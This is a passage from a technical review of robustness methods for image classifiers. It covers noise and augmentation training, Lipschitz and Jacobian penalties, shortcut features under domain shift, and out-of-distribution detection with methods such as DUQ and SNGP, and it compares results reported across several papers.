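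Much of the disagreement therefore comes from details of the procedure. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues required a minimum clean accuracy, which limited them to weak noise when they applied it to whole images. Rusak and colleagues kept half the images clean, which let them use a σ of 0.5 and lose only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. They attribute the negative result of Geirhos and colleagues to much more severe noise. None of the ImageNet experiments varied only one of these factors, but a CIFAR-10 comparison by Kireev and colleagues supports the idea that keeping some images clean matters. Adding noise to every image lowered accuracy on the other corruptions, even at the best σ, whereas adding it to half the images raised accuracy.

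Scores are also not comparable between papers that apply the corruptions differently. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and compression alters the noise in them. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on shot noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light. It made over a third fewer errors than the baseline when they applied the noise directly, but only 6% fewer on the published files.

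### Why fog and contrast get worse

Yin and colleagues explain the accuracy losses on fog and contrast in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from gradual changes across the picture (low frequencies) to differences between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them. Noise therefore obscures the weak high-frequency part of an image first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the low frequencies, which are the ones that fog and contrast changes mainly affect.

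A linear classifier with two independent inputs shows how this works. The low-frequency input averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The high-frequency input averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best weights are proportional to the average divided by the variance, which gives 1 and 10, so each input contributes 1 to an average score of 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both inputs raises their variances from 1 and 0.01 to 1.09 and 0.1. The best weights become about 0.92 and 1, and the contributions become 0.92 and 0.1. If fog shifts the low-frequency input by 1 towards the other class, the classifier fitted without noise keeps half its average score, but the one fitted with noise keeps only about a tenth.

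Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by filtering images. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images without high frequencies, using no noise or adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, but rose from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur. Removing high frequencies was enough to reproduce the trade-off. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast. The same filter slightly lowered accuracy on both corruptions on CIFAR-10, so the evidence from removing low frequencies is mixed.

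Another of their experiments shows that frequency is not the whole explanation. They created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest, although the training should have helped if only the frequencies mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry too much of their information in the low frequencies.

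Smoothness itself may be another cause. Lowering the contrast of two images brings them closer together. If they were 10 apart and are now 2 apart, a network with Lipschitz constant L can separate their scores by at most 2L instead of 10L. To restore the original difference, the network would have to be five times steeper. Fog also lowers contrast, so this effect would fit the steady decline in accuracy on both corruptions as the adversarial radius grows, although the experiments don't separate it from the frequency effect.

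### Avoiding the trade-off

Training on more varied images can improve accuracy on noise without reducing it on fog. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on uncorrupted images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because these are among the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 90% to 95% on fog, from 82% to 95% on contrast and from 77% to 86% on average, and it fell only on pixelation.

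Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added noise only to a random square of each image. The rest of the image stays clean, so the network can still use its high frequencies. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, noise over the whole image increased errors on fog by 7% and on contrast by 5%, while noise in squares reduced them by 2% and 4%.

Combining noise with changes in artistic style also helps. In experiments by Rusak and colleagues, a network trained with noise alone had an ImageNet-C accuracy of 44% on fog and 39% on contrast, close to the standard network's 46% and 39%. Adding stylised images raised accuracy to 57% on fog and 53% on contrast.

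AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, did better than any single smoothness method in the comparison by Kireev and colleagues. With its consistency term, it reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Adding a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as its input raised the scores to 89.6% and 61.1%, so adversarial training can still help when the augmentation is already varied. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, combined AugMix with mixup and with noise in the input and hidden layers, and report over 4% higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than with AugMix alone.

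AugMix still leaves models sensitive to some frequencies. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that it reduces sensitivity to some high and middle frequencies, and that adding wave patterns of many frequencies to the training images greatly reduces sensitivity at all of them. But low frequencies may need more than random perturbation. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that randomly perturbing them destroys the normal statistics of natural images.

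### Newer networks and Lipschitz constraints

These scores date from 2018 to 2022 and come from networks trained only on CIFAR or ImageNet. They are useful for comparing training methods but don't show what accuracy is possible today. Kireev and colleagues noted in 2021 that pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images substantially improves robustness to corruptions. Smoothness regularisation may help a network less after such pretraining, just as it helped less on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

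The more recent medical-imaging results of Mouton and colleagues, described earlier, show a similar trade-off between accuracy on corrupted and clean images.

Kireev and colleagues did not include a Lipschitz-constrained network, so their comparison doesn't show how well such networks handle corruptions. Researchers often study Lipschitz constraints for other reasons. For example, ul Abdeen and colleagues motivate their 2025 method with worst-case perturbations and summarise its results by accuracy, Lipschitz bounds and running time. Even the mildest defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C changes an image by 0.43 on average, which is more than the usual certified radius of 0.14.

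The best limit for corruptions is probably looser than the best limit for adversarial robustness. Of the constrained ResNet-18 networks that Chiron and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the one with a limit of 4 withstood attacks best, but its clean accuracy was only 78.2%. Kireev and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 83.4% of corrupted images correctly. To match that accuracy on corrupted images, a constrained network would realistically need a limit loose enough for its clean accuracy to exceed 83.4%.

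## Accuracy in new domains and under natural shifts

A corrupted test image shows the same scene as its clean original, so the features that identify the object are still present, if weaker. In a new domain, however, a feature that predicted the label in training may no longer do so. Limiting a classifier's slope does not stop it from relying on such a feature, and can increase that reliance.

### A flat classifier that relies on a shortcut

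Suppose each input has two features, which in training are (1, 3) for one class and (−1, −3) for the other. Only the first feature determines the label. The second is a shortcut, like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion images. A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) has a margin of 1 if w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The flattest such classifier is (0.1, 0.3), with a slope of 0.32. The classifier (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut, has a slope of 1.

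Now suppose the second feature reverses in a new domain, so that an example of the first class becomes (1, −3). The flat classifier gives it a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is wrong, while the steeper one still gives 1. The shift moves every input by 6, so the Lipschitz bound allows the score to change by up to 1.9 for the flat classifier and 6 for the steeper one. The actual changes are 1.8 and 0. (A full guarantee on the error also depends on how steeply the correct labels change.)

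The flat classifier relies on the shortcut because the shortcut is large. A feature's contribution to the margin is proportional to the square of its size, so the shortcut, which is the second feature, contributes 0.9 of the total margin of 1. If the shortcut were ±1/3 instead of ±3, the flattest classifier would have weights (0.9, 0.3), and it would still classify correctly, with a score of 0.8, after the shortcut reversed. Smoothing therefore helps against faint shortcuts, such as a weak texture, but encourages reliance on large ones, such as the background of a photograph.

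Exceptions in the training data can expose a shortcut, but a strong penalty can cancel their effect. Suppose the second feature is reversed in 1% of the training examples. The flattest classifier with a margin of at least 1 on every example is then (1, 0). Suppose training instead minimises the average hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin when that is positive and zero otherwise, plus a penalty of λ‖w‖². The flatter classifier that uses the shortcut has a loss of 1.8 on each exception, or 0.018 on average. The classifier (1, 0) has no loss, but its penalty is higher by 0.9λ. If λ is above 0.02, the shortcut classifier therefore has the lower total.

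### Jacobian penalties on digits and drawings

Hoffman and colleagues trained digit classifiers on MNIST and tested them on USPS, a collection of 2,007 handwritten digits that they enlarged from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels. Accuracy was 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with a Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three combined. The 0.9-point gain from the Jacobian penalty alone is weak evidence of an improvement, because the 95% intervals over five runs overlap (±0.7 points without regularisation and ±0.9 with the penalty).

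Weight decay improved accuracy by 2.9 points, although its network had a Jacobian norm on MNIST about four times that of the network with the Jacobian penalty. The flattest network was therefore not the most accurate in the new domain. The combination did best, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test weight decay and dropout without the Jacobian penalty, so its result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

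A later study found larger gains from penalising the Jacobian of a network's internal representation, the features from which its last layers predict the label. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, used PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth, and did the same with Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles. They added the penalty to ordinary training and to three methods that encourage the domains to share one representation:

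- DANN trains the representation so that a second network cannot predict which domain an image came from.
- CDANN does the same within each class.
- IRM encourages the same relation between representation and label in every domain.

| Method | PACS, without → with penalty | Office-Home | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7% → 79.7% | 54.7% → 55.9% | 50.9% → 54.5% |
| DANN | 79.2% → 81.6% | 56.1% → 58.3% | 51.1% → 55.7% |
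| CDANN | 80.3% → 83.3% | 56.3% → 59.1% | 52.2% → 57.7% |
| IRM | 72.6% → 76.0% | 54.6% → 56.9% | 53.7% → 59.9% |

The penalty raised accuracy on PACS by an average of 2.0 to 3.4 points. It also improved ordinary training, so it doesn't need to be combined with a domain-invariance method to be useful. As the penalty's strength increased, accuracy on PACS rose and then fell.

These experiments isolate the effect of adding the penalty, but not the effect of smoothness itself. Shui and colleagues measured the Jacobian at random blends of images from different training domains. They did not compare this with a penalty at the original images, or with ordinary training on the blends, so the benefit may partly come from where they sampled. The penalty also covers only the representation, so halving the representation and doubling the weights of the next layer would lower the penalty without changing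 any prediction.

ColorMNIST contains a shortcut similar to the one in the two-feature example. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images, depending on the domain. In the hardest test, colour matched the label in most of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The penalty raised accuracy from 26.8% to 29.1% for ordinary training and from 27.1% to 30.6% for CDANN, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Only IRM exceeded 50%, rising from 40.7% to 51.2%. In the other two tests, colour usually matched the label in one training domain and usually did not in the other, and the penalty raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 4.8 and 3.7 points.

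Shui and colleagues justify the penalty with the bound

error in the new domain ≤ average training error + κ + αε.

Here κ is the largest difference between the training domains' representations of the same class, and ε is the total variation distance from the new domain to the nearest training domain. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is practically 1 between photographs and sketches, because almost no image could belong to both domains. The factor α measures how far apart the representations of two inputs can be, and smoothing is meant to reduce it. But for a network without randomness, α is 1 unless the representation is constant. Shui and colleagues avoid this by treating the representation as slightly noisy, but with little noise α stays close to 1. The bound then exceeds the highest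 possible error, so it cannot explain the gains on PACS.

### Fair comparisons between methods

A gain over a weak baseline may disappear when the baseline is better tuned. Shui and colleagues used DomainBed, the framework Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020 to compare methods under the same conditions. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) recount in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training outperformed methods designed for new domains. Jeon and colleagues also cite WILDS, the benchmark of practical shifts described earlier, as evidence that existing methods perform poorly under such shifts.

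Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no current method gives large improvements across all kinds of shift. They also discuss how using the test domain to choose settings makes comparisons unfair. Shui and colleagues avoided this by using held-out images from the training domains to choose penalty strengths.

### When synthetic gains carry over

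*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* provides the main evidence that, for images, gains on synthetic shifts often fail to carry over to natural ones. It compares 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Besides effective robustness, it defines relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when the robustness method is added to a model. Suppose a standard network scores 76% on ordinary images and 65% on new photographs, and adversarial training lowers these scores to 66% and 60%. If standard networks that score 66% on ordinary images usually score 55% on the new photographs, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +5 points (60 − 55) and a relative robustness of −5 points (60 − 65).

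Adversarially trained networks showed this pattern on video, in a test that compared accuracy on one frame with accuracy on the worst of its neighbouring frames. On two video datasets, average effective robustness was +6.7 and +4.9 points, but relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 networks. Predictions changed less between similar frames, as expected of a smoother function, but were correct less often.

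Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, give counterexamples to the idea that synthetic changes never help with natural shifts. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that improvements on synthetic blur carried over to real blur. They also built ImageNet-R, with 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and tested several versions of a ResNet-50 on it:

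| Training | Ordinary images of the same classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255 per pixel | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| Speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% |
| Artistic styles | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes each image through an image-processing network after randomly distorting the network's weights and activations. Adversarial training gave the smallest gap between the two test sets but also the lowest accuracy on both. Its perturbation limit was 4/255, four times the value that worked best on CIFAR-10-C, so a smaller limit might have done better. Noise, the other method close to a gradient penalty, gained less than 2 points, while the more varied augmentations gained at least 5.

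None of the augmentations helped much on photographs from a new country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from street photographs taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. On photographs from France, error rates roughly doubled with every method, probably because the buildings and shopfronts look different there.

The two papers' results are compatible. The successful augmentations change an image's texture and sharpness, as blur and artistic style do, but they don't produce the changes that come with a different choice of subject or a street in another country. One of the main tests behind the negative result, a new set of ImageNet photographs called ImageNetV2, may also leave less room for improvement than it seems. Accuracy on it is 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a re-analysis that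 puts the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for how the new images were selected.

### Do augmented images need to stay close to the originals?

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, instead explain which augmentations work by whether they lead to weights where the loss is flat. To first order, a small change in the input has the same effect on the output as some small change in the weights, so they argue that training on images all around an original leads to such weights, which should help under any shift. An augmentation that produces no images near the original should not have this benefit.

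They tested five augmentations. RandAugment applies random transformations, PixMix mixes other pictures into an image, and StyleAug changes its artistic style. The second column below gives the share of augmented CIFAR-100 images within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original, and the other columns give accuracy:

| Augmentation | Share near the original | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10 under attack | PACS | OfficeHome |
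|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 69.5% | 30.6% | 22.3% | 79.8% | 68.2% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 84.8% | 30.7% | 29.3% | 82.1% | 68.5% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 80.4% | 33.1% | 23.7% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 89.4% | 38.5% | 34.8% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 68.1% | 43.3% | 8.9% | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 69.5% | 24.5% | 8.9% | 83.7% | 64.5% |

The CIFAR results partly support the claim, since the two augmentations with almost no nearby images did worst. But Yoo and Yoon's results contradict their further claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. PixMix produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix, yet it gave higher accuracy on all six corruption benchmarks.

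The claim holds up less well in new domains. StyleAug had the highest accuracy on PACS, although Yoo and Yoon write that it brings no robustness gains. StyleAug changes style and PACS domains differ in style, but this match can't fully explain the result, because StyleAug lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on OfficeHome, whose domains also differ in style. The PACS result also calls for caution because Yoo and Yoon gave StyleAug extra tuning and measured closeness on CIFAR and ImageNet but not on PACS.

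The theory also predicts that combining two augmentations should gain little if neither produces nearby images. On CIFAR-10-C, however, combining DeepAugment with StyleAug raised accuracy to 75.2%, 5.7 points above the better of the two. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix, a combination the theory supports, gained only 0.2 points over AugMix alone. Yoo and Yoon report a gain of 16.9 points for this combination because they compare it with DeepAugment alone.

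Their theory gives a bound of the form

error in the new domain ≤ loss on augmented images + total variation distance + complexity term.

Wider coverage around each image reduces the complexity term. Augmentation cannot reduce the distance term, because it measures the distance between the new domain and the original training data. If 10% of the test images come from a new domain and the rest from the training distribution, the distance term is at most 0.1, and the bound can be useful. If all the test images are sketches and none of the training images are, the distance term is practically 1, and the bound holds even if every prediction is wrong. Yoo and Yoon's bound therefore cannot explain why one augmentation does better than another on PACS.

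### Several shifts at once

Real shifts often combine several changes. Jeon and colleagues tested 26 methods and models on 168 pairs of training and test sets. In controlled datasets, they varied attributes such as background colour or hair colour to create three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation with the label, uneven numbers of examples, and attribute values absent from training. They also used three real datasets from WILDS, with images from wildlife cameras in new places, satellite images from new regions and years, and tumour images from new hospitals.

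Spurious correlations were the hardest shift, and adding another shift to them barely lowered accuracy further. Counterexamples made up 1% of the training data, as in the two-feature example, but this was not enough to solve the problem.

The benefit of augmentation depended on pretraining, here on ImageNet. The methods in this table use a ResNet-18 unless stated otherwise:

| Method | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real data, from scratch | Real data, pretrained |
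|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Average of four augmentations | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| ADA | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, no added method | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation is highly effective, but on the real datasets it lowered accuracy for networks trained from scratch. With pretraining, it raised accuracy by 6.7 points, about as much as switching to the larger ResNet-50. Of the methods, ADA is the closest to adversarial training because it adds adversarially perturbed inputs to the training set. It raised accuracy by 8.1 points for pretrained networks on real data, but changed it by at most 1.3 points in the other three settings. IRM, which gained the most from a Jacobian penalty on PACS, scored below ordinary training in all four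 settings.

### Aiming augmentation at the shift

Some augmentations vary only what is known to change between domains. For wildlife camera images, Copy-Paste places each animal on a different background. For tissue images, another augmentation varies the stain colours, which differ between hospitals. Both need expert knowledge, and Copy-Paste also needs each animal's outline.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, use input gradients to choose what to vary. Their method works on the image's frequencies, each of which has a strength and a position:

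1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each frequency.
2. Move these strengths towards those of an image from the new domain, furthest where the gradient is largest.
3. Keep the original positions, which preserve most of the image's structure, and rebuild the image.
4. Blend in some pixels from the new domain's image to restore detail, and train with the original label.

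A gradient penalty would reduce sensitivity in every direction. D-GAP instead trains the network on changes to the frequencies to which it is most sensitive. Wang and colleagues tested it on wildlife cameras (iWildCam), tumour images from another hospital (Camelyon17), bird calls and images of galaxies. The scores below are accuracies for Camelyon17 and Galaxy10. For the other two they are F1 scores, which give rare species as much weight as common ones:

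| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Fixed low-frequency mask instead of gradients | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Most of the gain came from mixing in frequencies from the new domain. Using gradients to choose the frequencies added only 0.3 to 2.9 points over a fixed mask. Pixel blending alone lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 by 21.6 points, perhaps because it overlays tissue from a second patient while keeping the first patient's label.

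D-GAP needs unlabelled images from the new domain, so it suits a hospital that has already collected scans with its new scanner, but not a product that must work anywhere. These images also give it an advantage over methods that don't use them. On PACS it reached 89.0%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary training. The training setups differ, but that baseline is higher than the 83.3% that Shui and colleagues reached with CDANN and a Jacobian penalty, which shows how much a reported gain depends on the baseline.

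Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large gradient doesn't necessarily identify a shortcut. In the two-feature example, the flat classifier (0.1, 0.3) is most sensitive to the shortcut, so randomising the most sensitive feature would push training towards (1, 0). With the smaller shortcut, the classifier is (0.9, 0.3), and the same rule would randomise the feature that determines the label.

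## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and confidence far from the data

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag an input if the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top label, is below a threshold. This works only if confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and limiting the network's slope doesn't ensure that.

### Confident errors under a slope limit

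Suppose a two-class classifier with score s gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If s rises from 0 at the decision boundary with slope 1, it reaches 10 at a distance of ten units, where the probability is 0.99995, even if all the training data lie within two units of the boundary. Lowering the slope to 0.1 only moves that probability out to a distance of 100.

Pixel values have a limited range, so two CIFAR images can be at most √3072 ≈ 55 apart. To guarantee a confidence below 0.9 over that distance, s must stay below 2.2, so the slope can be at most 0.04. But then the scores of two training images 10 apart could differ by at most 0.4. If those images belonged to different classes, the network could not give both correct labels a probability above 0.55.

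*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear in each. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray, which eventually stays in one region. From there every class score changes linearly with α, so the top class's lead grows in proportion to α and its probability tends to 1. Dividing all the scores by a fixed temperature only delays this.

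The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any region. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these inputs were no longer valid images, but at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95% after their pixels were clipped to the normal range.

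Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which Hein and colleagues also analyse, avoid the problem. Their scores are weighted sums of terms e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training point xᵢ. Far from all the training points, every term approaches zero, so the scores become nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

### Drifting towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. As inputs grew less like the training data, predictions tended to approach the optimal constant, which is the best prediction one can make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the class frequencies in the training data. For a network that predicts an age and its uncertainty, it is the average age with a wide spread.

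The pattern held on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. The test on Amazon reviews by new users is less convincing, because Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the network misclassified, and errors tend to come with lower confidence anyway.

Kang and colleagues explain this by the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the features of training inputs lie. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less in these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The biases, constants that each layer adds, then determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the optimal constant.

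The two results are compatible because the output depends on both the direction and the length of the input. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for any positive α. Suppose a familiar image gives one of two classes a logit lead of 5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993. An unfamiliar image of the same length might lie in a direction that the weights amplify less, giving a lead of only 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 10 raises its lead to 5. Kang and colleagues mostly studied inputs that change direction, such as blurred, rotated or redrawn images, while Hein's proof changes only the length.

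Predictions also fail to drift toward the constant when an unfamiliar input contains more of what the network responds to. Adversarially altered digits produced larger features than normal digits did, and predictions further from the constant. Adding impulse noise to photographs of faces had the same effects and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network treated rough texture as a sign of wrinkles.

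Where drift does occur, the choice of loss can make it useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for choosing any given class is −3.5, so the optimal constant prediction favours abstaining, and the network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

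Drift is often too weak for reliable detection. The first column of numbers below gives the average confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Hein and colleagues' experiments. They trained a second network to have low confidence on smoothed noise images, and a third to keep its confidence low on the worst perturbation of each noise image, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Low confidence on noise | Low confidence on worst-case noise |
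|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarially altered noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

With ordinary training, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts 78% of SVHN images. Flattening the confidence around noise images helped with noise and SVHN, but not with CIFAR-100 or classroom images, which look more like the training images. It also didn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 but remained finite.

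### Feature collapse

Distance from the training data seems a natural alternative to confidence for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, so most methods measure distance between features, the outputs of a late layer. This fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse. Smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse, because the smoothest possible network is a constant function, which maps every input to the same features.

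Ordinary training encourages collapse because keeping features that don't help predict the label doesn't reduce the training loss. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two independent inputs, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The label is the sign of the first input, apart from occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores the second. It therefore treats (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0), although 1000 is far outside the training data.

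Whether the network should flag (1, 1000) depends on what the second input means. Such an abnormal value matters if the input is a medical measurement, but the network should ignore it if the input is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which behaviour is correct. Forcing the network to respond to the second input may also make classification harder.

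Detection by distance therefore needs a lower limit on sensitivity as well as an upper one. The bi-Lipschitz condition requires the features h(x) to satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with L₁ above zero. The upper limit keeps small changes from moving familiar inputs far away, and the lower limit keeps different inputs apart.

### DUQ: distance to class centroids

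The method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class c a centroid e_c, a running average of the features of its training examples. The network multiplies the features of an input by a learned matrix W_c for each class and compares the result with the centroid:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the number of coordinates and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives K_c = 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. The prediction is the class with the largest K_c. Unlike ordinary class probabilities, these values need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to zero, and DUQ then flags the input.

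To prevent collapse, DUQ adds the two-sided penalty

λ(‖∇ₓ ΣK_c‖² − 1)²,

where the sum runs over the classes. A one-sided version penalises only gradients longer than 1. On the two moons dataset, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared both versions with no penalty. With the two-sided penalty, the network was certain only near the data. With the one-sided penalty or none, regions of high certainty extended well beyond the data. They presented this comparison as pictures of a single toy dataset, and their image experiments don't include the one-sided version.

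They call their explanation of why the two-sided penalty works "speculative", because the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to the gradient. In the two-input example, a network with a slope of exactly 1 along the first input incurs no penalty, even if it ignores the second. The formula for K_c suggests a partial explanation. If a training image lands exactly on its centroid and far from the others, K_c is at its peak and the gradient is zero. The two-sided penalty is then λ and the one-sided penalty is zero, so only the two-sided version discourages the network from mapping a whole class onto a single point.

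The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that the detector assigns a higher familiarity score to a random familiar input than to a random unfamiliar one. For each pair of datasets in the table, the network trains on the first, and the second provides the unfamiliar inputs. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Method | FashionMNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|
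| Standard classifier | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with two-sided penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five standard classifiers | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio from a generative model | 0.994 | 0.930 |

On FashionMNIST nearly all the improvement came from the centroids, and the penalty's gain of 0.007 was within the variation between runs. Strengthening the penalty from λ = 0.05 to λ = 1 lowered the score to 0.934, below the score with no penalty. The penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where DUQ without it did worse than a standard classifier. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy there by one percentage point and made each training epoch almost four times as long. At test time DUQ needs only one network, so it runs about four times as fast as the ensemble.

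The strength λ needs tuning without access to the unfamiliar inputs. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the value that best separated correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary validation images. This assumes that misclassified images and unfamiliar inputs affect K_c in similar ways.

### SNGP: residual layers and a Gaussian process

Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, obtain both limits on sensitivity from the structure of the network. Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), uses residual blocks of the form h(x) = x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits the Lipschitz constant of g to α. If α is below 1, the block cannot collapse two inputs, because

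‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖.

The block also stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + α. Over N blocks, the lower and upper limits become (1 − α)^N and (1 + α)^N. For 12 blocks, these are 0.28 and 3.1 with α = 0.1, but 0.00024 and 130 with α = 0.5, so distances can shrink almost to zero. A small α preserves distances better but keeps each block close to the identity, so the network can learn less.

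Real classifiers also compress images into shorter feature vectors, so they can't guarantee that distances are preserved exactly. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) consider strict preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and instead tune the limit on validation data.

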